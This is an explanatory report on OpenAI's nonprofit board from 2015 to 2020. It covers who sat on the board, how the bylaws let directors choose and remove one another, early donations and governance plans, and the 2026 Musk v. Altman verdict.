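# OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2015–2020: who sat on it, who chose them and whom they answered to

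## OpenAI, its nonprofit board and the records of who sat on it

OpenAI, the California company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a charity. Its founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Three days later they announced a nonprofit research laboratory co-chaired by Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. They said that donors had committed $1 billion, but contributions between 2016 and 2020 came to only about $133.2 million, according to a motion OpenAI (2025) filed to end a lawsuit Musk had brought.

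OpenAI's leaders concluded that donations would not pay for the research they planned, and in March 2019 they announced OpenAI LP, a company in which outside investors could earn a capped return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Staff and spending moved into the new company, and the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The nonprofit now looked like a small charity on paper, but its board still controlled the company Microsoft had invested in.

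### A board with no shareholders above it

OpenAI, Inc. had no shareholders, who in an ordinary company elect the directors and can remove them. Its certificate of incorporation, a copy of which accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California's charity registry, ruled out capital stock. The certificate also dedicated the charity's property irrevocably to its purposes and barred any director, officer or private person from a share of its income. If the charity closed, any assets left after it paid its debts had to go to another charity or to government.

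The bylaws gave only the directors, under the title of members, the power to vote a director out. A state attorney general can sue a charity and the tax authorities can revoke its tax exemption, but neither can choose its board.

Altman presented the absence of shareholders as an advantage. In a 2017 remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a campaign document in favour of nonprofit control, he said that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions for shareholders' benefit and wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". Humanity as a whole could not supervise the board, so day-to-day accountability depended on who the directors were and how seriously they took their duty.

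A charity director owes that duty to the charity's purpose, not to its founders, donors or investors. The 2015 certificate gave OpenAI's purpose as providing "funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", with the results to benefit the public. In April 2020 OpenAI changed this to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity. The campaigners behind the open letter argue from the newer wording that any wish to build AGI must come second to that purpose. Their argument fits the 2020 text well but the 2015 text less well, since a director reading the certificate in 2016 would have found something close to an instruction to fund the technology's development.

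One person could hold several roles at OpenAI. A director is a voting member of the nonprofit's board. An officer, such as the president or treasurer, runs the organisation's affairs under the board. Officers, advisers and donors have no vote on the board unless they are also directors. Musk was both a director and a donor. Chris Clark, OpenAI's first chief operating officer, was for a time both its president and a director, which made him an insider director, meaning one who also worked for OpenAI. A director who did not work for OpenAI could still have a financial interest in its business, and so was not necessarily independent.

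Musk and Altman were publicly called co-chairs. The bylaws have headings for a president, a secretary and a treasurer but none for a chair, and the California registration lists the two men only as directors.

### The directors, 2015 to 2020

Eleven people sat on the board between 2015 and 2020. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* (November 2023) reconstructs the membership from tax returns, archived web pages and the directors' LinkedIn profiles. The table combines that work with the tax data and OpenAI's court filing. A question mark means the date is approximate or the evidence for it is weak.

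| Director | Joined | Left | OpenAI employee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | December 2015 | 21 February 2018 | No |
| Sam Altman | December 2015 | Still serving at end of 2020 | Not at first; chief executive from 2019 |
| Chris Clark | 2016 at the latest (?) | 2017 (?) | Yes, chief operating officer |
| Holden Karnofsky | March 2017 | Still serving at end of 2020 | No |
| Greg Brockman | 2017 (?) | Still serving at end of 2020 | Yes, chief technology officer |
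| Ilya Sutskever | 2017 (?), by February 2018 | Still serving at end of 2020 | Yes, research director |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 (?) | Still serving at end of 2020 | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Still serving at end of 2020 | No |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 (?) | November 2019 (?) | No |
| Tasha McCauley | 2018 (?) | Still serving at end of 2020 | No |
| Shivon Zilis | March 2019 (?), by end of 2020 | Still serving at end of 2020 | No, but paid $200,000 in 2020 |

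Eight directors were therefore in place at the end of 2020, three of whom worked for OpenAI.

Jonathan Levy, who signed the certificate of incorporation, may have been a twelfth board member. The 2016 and 2017 tax returns list him as an officer, and Loeber put a question mark against his name. The California registration lists Clark as "President and Director" but Levy only as "Secretary and Treasurer", which strongly suggests that Levy was not a director.

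### Reading the records

Most of the table is based on Form 990, the return that a US charity files each year with the tax authorities. It lists everyone who was a director at any time in the year, so it is a poor guide to who served together. The 2018 return lists Musk alongside D'Angelo and Yoon, although he left in February, before D'Angelo joined in April and Yoon, according to her own profile, in September. OpenAI marked Musk's entry "Resigned 22118", meaning 21 February 2018, but gave no dates for the other directors.

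The returns may also contain mistakes. Hoffman's LinkedIn profile lists him as joining the board in March 2018, but he is missing from the 2018 return and appears only in the 2019 one. Either OpenAI left him off the 2018 federal filing or his profile is wrong.

Job titles can also be mistaken for board seats. In ProPublica's data, Sutskever's title for 2017 and 2018 is an abbreviation of "research director", which was a job. Dario Amodei had the same title in 2018, and none of Loeber's lists of the board includes him. Loeber lists Altman, Brockman, Karnofsky and Sutskever as the directors who remained after Musk left in February 2018, which is better evidence that Sutskever had a seat.

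The pay columns are more helpful if read together. A charity reports what it paid each person and, separately, what related organisations paid them. The nonprofit paid Sutskever $175,000 in 2018 and nothing in 2020, when he still worked for OpenAI but related organisations paid him $298,372. A reader who checked only the first column would mistake him for an unpaid outsider that year.

State registrations can list an out-of-date board. California requires a charity to register within thirty days of receiving assets. OpenAI received its first assets on 7 January 2016, and the attorney general's office stamped its form on 28 August 2017, more than eighteen months late. The form lists Clark, Levy, Musk and Altman, but not Karnofsky, who had joined in March. Somebody probably drew up the list before he joined and filed it months later, since the form also gives the date of a tax letter from November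 2016 and the names fit the board of that winter. So Brockman's absence from the form does not prove that he joined after August.

A company's web page can be unreliable even when it is current, because the company can change it at any time. Archived copies preserve what a page contained on a given day, but they don't help when two pages from the same day disagree. On 11 March 2019, an OpenAI blog post listed Zilis as a director and omitted Yoon, while OpenAI's new homepage listed Yoon and omitted Zilis. Yoon's dates come entirely from LinkedIn profiles, which are no more reliable because people write their own.

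OpenAI has also published old emails on its website during its dispute with Musk. They are useful because they were written at the time, but OpenAI chose which ones to release, and the plans they describe may not have been carried out. On 20 November 2015, Altman told Musk in one of these emails that the board would consist of the two of them and Sutskever, and that they would announce a plan to elect two outsiders. But the 2016 tax return listed Musk, Altman and Clark as the directors.

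Testimony has a different weakness, because witnesses in 2026 were recalling conversations from as long ago as 2015, with a great deal of money and reputation at stake. Pleadings are less reliable still, since lawyers write them to win. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) accused him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI", so it would be unwise to reconstruct his years as a director from that document alone.

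Such papers are most useful where they agree with something older. OpenAI's motion has Musk resigning with effect from 21 February 2018, and the tax return that OpenAI filed years before the lawsuit has the same date. (Loeber has 20 February, perhaps the day of the announcement.)

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued over OpenAI's turn to profit in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, the day before a hearing, and sued again in federal court in August. The defendants included Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk gave $38 million in the early years. He argued that these gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding obligation to use the money for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had broken it and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business. He accused Microsoft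 of helping them. Musk and his AI company, xAI, brought 26 claims against OpenAI's side, and the court dismissed many of them early on.

OpenAI tried to stop the rest of Musk's case before trial, arguing among other things that he had never given it any cash. He had paid two donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose sponsor legally owns the donations, and YC, which acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, receiving tax-deductible gifts on its behalf. Those bodies had then passed money on to OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case proceed in January 2026. In FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she describes a dispute over large donations "that Musk made to OpenAI, Inc. during the company's infancy", wording that conflicts with OpenAI's argument. The Republic reported that she also drew on Brockman's diary, where he wrote in 2017 that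 "maybe we should just flip to a for profit".

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and dealt with only three claims, but it included 11 days of testimony, more than twenty witnesses and hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk, Brockman and Zilis, who had all been directors before 2021, testified. The documents in the case include both versions of the charity's certificate and an exchange from March 2019, in which Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the profit-making company and Musk asked him to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it.

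On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims. They found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the finding at once and dismissed the claims, along with the one against Microsoft. Musk had sought Altman's removal from the board and a sum that Goldman put at $150 billion and Local News Matters at $134 billion.

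OpenAI argued that the harm Musk complained of came before the cut-off date for each claim. The American Bazaar gave those dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. They appear to be the dates of Musk's federal complaint and its first amendment, counted back by time limits of two or three years. Everything that happened on the board between 2015 and 2020 falls before the earliest of them. The jurors could therefore reject the case without resolving the rival accounts of who had promised what to whom in OpenAI's early years, and they did. The verdict form, as described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), has answers only on the time limit.

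Musk said in a statement that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, expected to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal without waiting for the claims and counterclaims she had left out of the trial. She did not sound encouraging, pointing out that whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

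## How the bylaws let directors choose and remove one another

Two documents governed OpenAI's board. The certificate of incorporation, which Jonathan Levy filed in Delaware, consists of eight short articles, mostly about the charity's purpose and tax status. It doesn't fix the number of directors, set their terms or name the first ones. The detailed rules are in the bylaws, which run to eleven pages and took effect on 4 January 2016. OpenAI filed the two documents together in California.

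### One group of people, two capacities

Levy, as incorporator, appointed the first directors. The directors then in office chose all later ones, acting as the charity's "members". Anyone elected to the board became a member, and anyone who left it, for whatever reason, immediately stopped being one.

The directors, as members, could elect and remove each other, fill vacancies, set the size of the board (from one to seven) and amend the bylaws. They could also vote on closing the charity, selling substantially all its assets or changing its certificate. As the board, they ran the charity, appointed its officers and controlled its grants.

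Calling the same people both members and directors follows from Delaware law, which has no separate statute for charities. *New Day for Nonstock Corporations* (Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher, 2011) explains that Delaware applies its general company law to corporations without stock, mostly by reading "members" for "stockholders". Somebody therefore has to do the stockholders' job of electing directors. The paper gives the example of a museum whose voting members may be the same people as its directors, so OpenAI's arrangement was not unusual.

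At OpenAI, only the directors had a member's right to object if the board rewrote the bylaws. Some other nonprofits give that right to people outside the board. The Taipei American School Foundation, also a Delaware nonprofit, counts parents among its members. In 2019 its board took away the parents' vote on the bylaws, and one parent sued. In *Chen v. Taipei American School Foundation*, Zurn (2023) ruled that the parent had a valid claim to pursue, because Delaware law gives the power to amend bylaws to the members entitled to vote.

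The bylaws called for the members to elect directors every year, by a majority of the votes of those present in person or by proxy. But a director stayed in office until the members elected a successor, so if nobody held an election, the same people remained on the board. The members could also remove a director at any time "with or without cause", so they did not have to show misconduct or give a reason.

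The 2016 text reserves no seat for a founder, a donor or an employee. A donor who negotiated for a seat, as Open Philanthropy did in 2017, still needed the members to elect its candidate, and under this text they could vote him out the next day. Donating also gave no control over how OpenAI spent the money, because the charity kept "complete control and discretion" over every contribution unless the board resolved otherwise in a particular case.

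### Counting the votes

Each director had one vote. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. A majority of those present decided each vote. Meetings of the members followed the same rules unless the bylaws, the certificate or Delaware law provided otherwise.

On paper, the rules for acting without a meeting differed depending on whether the directors acted as the board or as the members. The board needed written consent from every director, while the members needed only as many signatures as it would take to pass the motion at a meeting where every member attended and voted.

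A quorum is a majority of the directors. If only a quorum attends, a majority of those present can pass an ordinary motion. Members acting in writing need a majority of all the directors, the same number as a quorum.

| Directors in office | Quorum | Fewest votes that carry an ordinary motion at a bare quorum | Signatures for the members to remove a director | Signatures for the board to act in writing |
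|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

If only five of the eight directors attended a meeting, three of them could therefore make an ordinary decision for the board.

Removing a director at a meeting probably took a majority of the whole board, including any directors who were absent. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher summarise the Delaware provision on removal as referring to a majority of everyone entitled to vote in an election of directors, and OpenAI's bylaws were subject to the statute on such points. On that reading, removing a director from a board of eight took five votes at a meeting, the same as the number of signatures needed to do it in writing.

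The bylaws set a lower threshold for the annual election, which required only a majority of the votes present. With five of eight members attending, three votes could replace a sitting director. A director who had many opponents and often missed meetings was therefore more at risk from a poorly attended annual meeting than from a motion to remove.

The advantage of written consent was that it required no meeting or prior notice. In *Rainbow Mountain v. Begeman* (2017), a Delaware case about another nonstock corporation, four of the six members signed a consent in place of their annual meeting, an example that matches the six-person row of the table. Delaware law and that corporation's bylaws both required their signatures to arrive within 60 days of the earliest one.

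To remove one of their own, the directors had to act as members rather than as the board. OpenAI's bylaws would have let the board remove a director if the certificate allowed it, but the certificate has no such clause. Even with that clause, a written board resolution would have needed the signature of the director being removed. The other directors didn't need that signature when they acted as members.

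Decisions about officers' jobs, by contrast, required the board to act as a body. Altman was both a director and the president in 2020, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020). Under the 2016 rules, five of the eight members could have ended his directorship in writing before he knew about it. To dismiss him as president as well, they would have needed either the signature of everyone still on the board or a meeting. Notice of a meeting had to reach each director at least 48 hours ahead by telephone or email, or four days ahead by post. It had to give the date, place and time, but didn't have to state the purpose.

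### What this meant for a founder

On the three-person board listed in the 2016 tax return (Musk, Altman and Clark), any two directors could remove the third. Neither Musk's donations nor the title of co-chair carried extra votes. The Associated Press, in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, refers to four founding directors, and on a board of four, removing one would have taken three votes.

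A founder had no veto or casting vote. Only the president or two directors together could call a special meeting, so a founder could not call one alone. The president, rather than the two co-chairs, chaired the board's meetings.

Founders could still vote on their own removal, because nothing in the bylaws disqualified them. Removing a director took three votes on a board of either four or five. A founder with one ally could therefore block removal on a board of four, but not on a board of five. Loeber's reconstruction implies that there were five directors in early 2018, just before Musk left, so three of the other four could have removed him.

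A founder who lost such a vote would have had poor prospects in court, judging by a Delaware case from two years before the bylaws. Bishop Macram Max Gassis was the public face of a charity for Sudan that bore his name and had raised more than $25 million. As at OpenAI, its only members were its directors. They voted him off the board in August 2013 after disputes over spending, his manner and whether the charity was in effect his own. Glasscock (2014), in *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery*, held that the removal was valid. Because it also ended the bishop's membership, he no longer had standing to dispute who else was on the board.

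That charity's bylaws required a two-thirds vote for removal. OpenAI's required only a majority, so an OpenAI founder had less protection than the bishop.

The case also shows that directors can lose their seats when a board revives a neglected election clause. The Sudan charity's board began holding annual votes in 2011, after some years without re-electing its directors. Two of the bishop's supporters lost their seats in the first two rounds. He saw a plot to isolate him, while the directors on the other side said a lawyer had told them the bylaws required the elections. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's bylaws contained a similar clause, which any majority that wanted to change the board could have used.

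### A charity with no members, and its members

The bylaws define OpenAI's members, but the seventh article of its certificate of incorporation, signed less than a month earlier, states that "The corporation shall not have any members."

If the bylaws conflict with the certificate of incorporation, the certificate prevails under Delaware law. Taken alone, that rule would leave OpenAI with no members, and only members could elect or remove directors.

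The certificate must comply with the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which requires nonstock corporations to have members, so the seventh article cannot take full effect as written. A court could apply the bylaws' definition of members. It could also disregard that definition and treat OpenAI as a corporation whose documents fail to identify any members, in which case the statute gives membership to whoever is entitled to vote for the directors. At OpenAI the directors held that vote, so they would be the members either way.

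Under the statute, a corporation's failure to have members also does not dissolve it or invalidate otherwise valid acts. Delaware's legislature added this protection in 2010, five years before OpenAI was founded, when it also made the requirement to have members explicit. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher report that many nonprofits had never set out who their members were, which cast doubt on whether the people running them had validly taken office.

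The most likely explanation for the seventh article is that its drafter meant there would be no members apart from the board. OpenAI later used the word that way in its 2020 tax return, answering "No" both when asked whether it had members and when asked whether members or anyone else could elect directors. Both answers are wrong under the bylaws, but they make sense if "members" means people outside the board.

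### Eight directors and seven seats

The 2016 bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, but the board had eight at the end of 2020.

The members could have changed the limit on the board's size by amending the bylaws, which required only a majority vote and no outside approval. A new certificate could also have changed it, since Delaware lets a corporation put in its certificate anything that could go in its bylaws. OpenAI amended its certificate on 23 April 2020, according to the citations in the letter Not for Private Gain. The letter quotes the new purpose clause but nothing about the size of the board.

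April 2020 is too late a date for the creation of the eighth seat, because OpenAI's web pages already showed eight directors on 11 March 2019. The pages disagreed only about whether one of the eight was Yoon or Zilis. If every uncertain date in Loeber's timeline is right, the board had eight directors by the end of 2018, or seven without Hoffman, who is missing from that year's tax return. He may have had to wait for an eighth seat to be created, or the return may have left him out by mistake.

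OpenAI reported no significant changes to its governing documents on its 2020 return, but this does not necessarily rule out an amendment, because the question covers only the time since the charity filed its previous return. OpenAI signed the 2020 return on 15 November 2021. If it filed the 2019 return on a similar timetable, its answer covers roughly the year from November 2020. This would also explain how OpenAI could report no changes after rewriting its statement of purpose in April 2020.

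The members most plausibly raised the limit in 2018 or early 2019, though neither the 2017 registration nor the 2020 return contains an amended text that would prove it. The majority rule seems to have survived. *Non-profit motives*, a press article from November 2023, describes a board of six on which a majority of directors could still add or remove a colleague.

If everyone had instead forgotten about the limit, the eighth director would have had a doubtful claim to the seat, but the board's decisions would probably have stood. Delaware courts recognise a "de facto director", a label that *Chancery Addresses Charitable Nonstock Corporations* (2012) applies to someone who takes a seat without the proper formalities. In the bishop's case, three of the eight seats were in doubt. The court held that even if all three directors lacked a valid claim, that alone could not undo what the board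 did during their tenure, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery* (2014). The extra seat at OpenAI could still have mattered in a close vote on removal, because a majority takes five votes on a board of eight but only four on a board of seven.

### Directors with an interest in a deal

The bylaws did not forbid OpenAI to do business with its own directors. Their rule covers contracts with a director or officer, with any organisation in which one of them has a financial interest, and with any organisation where one of them is also a director or officer. Such a contract is not invalid merely because of the conflict if it meets either of two conditions:

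- The board or a committee knows the material facts, and a majority of the directors without an interest approve the contract in good faith.
- The contract is fair to OpenAI at the time the board or committee authorises it.

Directors with an interest in a contract counted towards the quorum, and their votes for it did not in themselves invalidate it. The directors without an interest could approve the contract even if there were too few of them to form a quorum. If two directors on a board of three part-owned a company that wanted to rent OpenAI an office, they could attend the meeting and vote for the lease. The third director's approval, given in good faith and with knowledge of the facts, would satisfy the first condition. On a board of eight with three interested directors, the condition would require the approval of three of the other five.

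This rule is permissive because its second condition requires no approval from a disinterested director, although anyone defending the contract would have to show that it was fair. The bylaws also required directors to follow any conflict-of-interest policy that OpenAI had, which left stricter standards to other documents, including the rules OpenAI announced for its capped-profit company in 2019.

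Ordinary companies can also protect such a contract by having their stockholders vote on it, but Delaware doesn't let nonprofits use a members' vote this way. Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher trace the reason to *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case in which the state's supreme court noted that directors run a charity for its beneficiaries, not its members. At OpenAI a members' vote would have served no purpose anyway, because the directors would only have been approving their own decision a second time.

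Not for Private Gain argues, quoting Delaware case law, that even approval by disinterested directors does not bind a charity to a transaction that poses "a clear threat" to its purpose or assets. It opposes a restructuring proposed years later, but the limit applied to OpenAI's board from the start.

### The audit committee

The bylaws barred employees only from the audit committee. OpenAI had to have this committee in any tax year when it was subject to registration in California and had gross revenues of $2 million or more. Its 2020 revenue was low compared with earlier years but still above that threshold, at about $3.5 million.

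The bylaws barred all staff from the committee, expressly including the president and the treasurer. They also barred anyone with a material financial interest in an entity doing business with OpenAI. At the end of 2020, the staff rule alone excluded Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The board could appoint people who were not directors, but it could not pay them more than directors received for serving on the board.

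The committee recommended an outside auditor, negotiated the fee, checked that the charity's finances were in order and decided whether to accept the audit. It also had to approve any other work the auditor's firm did for OpenAI. But the full board, including insiders, appointed the committee's members and had the final say on hiring or dismissing the auditor. The bylaws gave the committee no part in choosing directors.

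## The founding directors, 2015 to 2016

Of the five people Altman first proposed to govern OpenAI, only he and Musk ever joined its board. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested that a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and that the researchers would earn "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. Musk replied that this was "Probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the fuller plan Altman sent on 24 June.

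### Plans for a board of five

Under the June plan, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates of Microsoft, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

In October Altman was still trying to get a donation from Gates and hoped to "have him locked down next week", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Altman now proposed a "Safety Board", which would hold the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. He and Musk would be its first members and might add three others over the following year. Musk answered that governance was "critical", because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

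In the email of 20 November, Altman planned a board of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two elected outsiders. He also proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that the researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. The bylaws that took effect six weeks later have no such clause. The directors could still have blocked a release under their general powers, but the bylaws did not require anyone to ask them first.

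| Date | Source of the names | Who was to govern, or did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman's email | Musk, Altman, Gates, Omidyar, Moskovitz |
| October 2015 | Altman's email | Musk and Altman, with up to three more later |
| November 2015 | Altman's email | Musk, Altman, Sutskever and two elected outsiders |
| December 2015 | Altman's press interview | Musk and Altman |
| 2016 | Tax return and California registration | Musk, Altman and Clark, possibly also Levy |

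### Two co-chairs, and three, four or five directors

Around the launch, Altman told *Vanity Fair*, in an interview that Loeber cites, that he and Musk were the only directors. Neither co-chair could outvote the other until Clark joined the board. So either Levy, as incorporator, appointed Clark as one of the initial directors, or Musk and Altman both voted for him.

The Associated Press article that refers to four founding directors names only Altman. It draws on OpenAI's application for tax exemption, and the standard application form lists officers, directors and trustees together. So does the California registration form, which has four names, including Levy's. A reporter who counted the names on such a list would get four even if Levy was only an officer.

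The 2016 tax return is inconsistent about the number of directors. Three people have the job title of director, but four are ticked as directors in the raw data on Siviq, a website that republishes charities' returns. Another line gives the number of voting board members as five.

The data don't show which person each tick belongs to. The fourth is probably Levy's, because he is listed straight after Musk, Altman and Clark. Brockman comes next, but his title that year was "CTO", which OpenAI changed to "Director/CTO" on the following year's return. Levy's title never included the word "director" either, so his status is less clear than the California form alone suggests. The evidence establishes three directors and possibly a fourth.

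The figure of five may be a mistake. Filers are supposed to give the number at the end of the year, but someone completing the form in 2017 could have counted Holden Karnofsky, who joined that March. Or they could have given the number of planned seats, which was five in all three of Altman's proposals.

OpenAI also reported that four of the five were independent, but at most three could have met the tax return's definition. That definition excludes anyone on the charity's payroll and anyone whose loan to the charity has to appear on the return. Clark was on the payroll, and Altman had made such a loan.

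### Clark, Levy and Y Combinator

Clark was an administrator and local politician who held elected office in Mountain View, the California city where Y Combinator had its offices, throughout his time on OpenAI's board. He studied political science at Stanford and worked at Green Dot, a payment card company, and Canonical, the software company behind the Ubuntu operating system, according to The Org's *Chris Clark*. *Mountain View's Annual City Council Reorganization for 2026* (2026), published by the City of Mountain View, shows that he sat on the city council from January 2013 to January 2021. He was mayor in 2014, the city's youngest up to then, according to Mountain View Voice.

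At OpenAI he handled much of the paperwork. He certified the bylaws as secretary in January 2016, and the California form lists him as president. He kept the charity's books and reviewed the tax return with its preparer before presenting it to the board's finance committee.

The 2016 return lists Clark as working 20 hours a week for OpenAI, which paid him $40,942, and 20 for a related organisation, which paid him $164,871. The related organisation was probably YC Research, a nonprofit that Altman had started at Y Combinator and that later became OpenResearch. OpenAI's first recruits received what Brockman called an "official YCR offer letter", and Clark later became OpenResearch's chief operating officer. The return also lists weekly hours at a related organisation for the other directors, with five for Altman, two for Levy and none for Musk.

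Less is on record about Levy. The certificate of incorporation lists his address as 335 Pioneer Way, Mountain View, which was Y Combinator's address. That alone is weak evidence that he worked there, because OpenAI's California form lists the same address for everyone, including Musk. But in November 2015 Altman suggested using Y Combinator's legal team to get the laboratory started, and he copied "our GC" (general counsel) into the email of 20 November. OpenAI removed the lawyer's name before publishing the email. Levy incorporated the charity 18 days after it was sent, so he was probably a Y Combinator lawyer and may have been the general counsel himself.

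Musk had objected to the original name, YC AI. He wanted an organisation "independent from (but supported by) YC", and he got a separate corporation with a neutral name. But Y Combinator still provided substantial support. Altman had offered a spare building in Mountain View as early as June. The first job offers came with a salary of $175,000 and 0.25% of each batch of start-ups that Y Combinator funded while the recruit was there. Musk complained that combining this stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives", though he then offered SpaceX stock as well. By February 2016 new recruits could take their annual bonus in shares of Y Combinator or SpaceX, each run by one of OpenAI's co-chairs.

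People with ties to Y Combinator held two of the board's three votes, or three of four if Levy had a vote. They did not necessarily vote together against Musk. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk the terms of a proposed deal for $60 million of Microsoft computing for $10 million and asked for his feedback.

### The money behind the seats

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI. On 22 November 2015 Musk told Brockman that this would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

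At the trial, Musk agreed that he had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars and said he had given $38 million (*I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*, 2026). That is compatible with OpenAI's figures, which are less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk gave a little over a quarter of everything OpenAI received by the end of 2020, and the total was about 13% of the sum announced.

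For 2016, OpenAI reported contributions of $13,784,637, including a non-cash gift of $3,784,637 valued as a "Loan Balance". Altman had lent the charity $3,750,000 for its operations, and its interest expense for the year was $34,637. The gift equals the sum of these two amounts, so Altman evidently forgave both the loan and the interest. The charity ended the year with liabilities of only $92,657.

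The Associated Press found a larger loan from Altman, of $10 million, in OpenAI's application for tax exemption, but the tax return lists the original principal as $3.75 million. Altman may have agreed to lend up to $10 million, with OpenAI drawing only part of it, so $3.75 million is the safer figure for what he lent. OpenAI reported that the loan had a written agreement and that the board or a committee had approved it.

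The remaining contributions come to exactly $10 million. The public copy of the return withholds the donors' names, but OpenAI counted the whole sum as public support. Tax rules allow this for money from another public charity, but not for a gift of that size from one person or a private foundation. This is consistent with the money having come from Musk through YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator. His foundation gave YC.org $10 million, and YC.org gave OpenAI $10 million later in the year. The two co-chairs therefore seem to have paid for almost all of OpenAI's first year, Musk through YC.org and Altman by writing off a debt.

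Musk later gave $5 million a quarter and paid $3 million a year in rent for the main office "for some period of time", according to his testimony in *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. At that rate, his gifts came to $20 million a year excluding rent, more than the $11.2 million OpenAI spent in 2016. The charity could not easily have replaced his money when he stopped the payments in 2017.

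No contract set the terms of Musk's giving, as he acknowledged under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on the founding mission and the charity's charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. The 2015 charter ruled out private gain, but its only commitment on openness was that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". (The Verge's list of exhibits attributes a different purpose clause to the 2015 charter, but OpenAI adopted that clause in 2020.) Savitt also pressed Musk on whether he had backed out of his commitment, which visibly irritated him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The lack of a contract probably hurt both sides, since it would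 also have made it hard for OpenAI to collect the rest of the billion.

### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

OpenAI applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016. The Internal Revenue Service approved it on 3 November, effective from the day of incorporation.

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in the application that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit organisations and did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It said it would make its research freely available and regularly release its results and software, but keep its intellectual property. Its research plans included a robot that could do housework and a program that could learn many different games.

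The co-chairs, Musk and Altman, already knew that the openness OpenAI promised might not last. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to them and Brockman that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the finished technology but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". In March Brockman sent Musk a draft answer for *Wired* magazine, saying that giving away research was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, and Musk approved that too. None of this contradicts what OpenAI said it would do in 2016, but the passages the Associated Press quotes from the application don't mention that the openness might be temporary.

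Musk also had doubts about making OpenAI a charity. In November 2015 he suggested to Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. In December 2016, a month after OpenAI received the exemption, he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". Such doubts do not make the application false. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical and that a charity may change its plans if it reports the changes on its annual returns, as OpenAI did.

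### Why the laboratory's leaders had no seats

Brockman recruited the staff and Sutskever led the research, but neither was a director at the launch. The emails contain some clues about why, but no explicit reason.

In the June plan Altman wrote that whoever ran the team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". He did not explain why, but he also wanted the researchers' pay to be "uncorrelated to what they build", to reduce conflicts of interest. He seems to have wanted some separation between the people building the technology and those deciding how to use it. That would explain why Brockman does not appear in any of the three plans for the board.

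It doesn't account for Sutskever, whom Altman included in November. Timing may have been the problem, since it would have been risky to make him a director before knowing whether he was coming. On 11 December, three days after Levy incorporated the charity, Altman told Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. Musk asked whether Sutskever had "come back with a solid yes". At 12:15, a little over an hour before the announcement was due, Altman replied that Sutskever "just gave his word".

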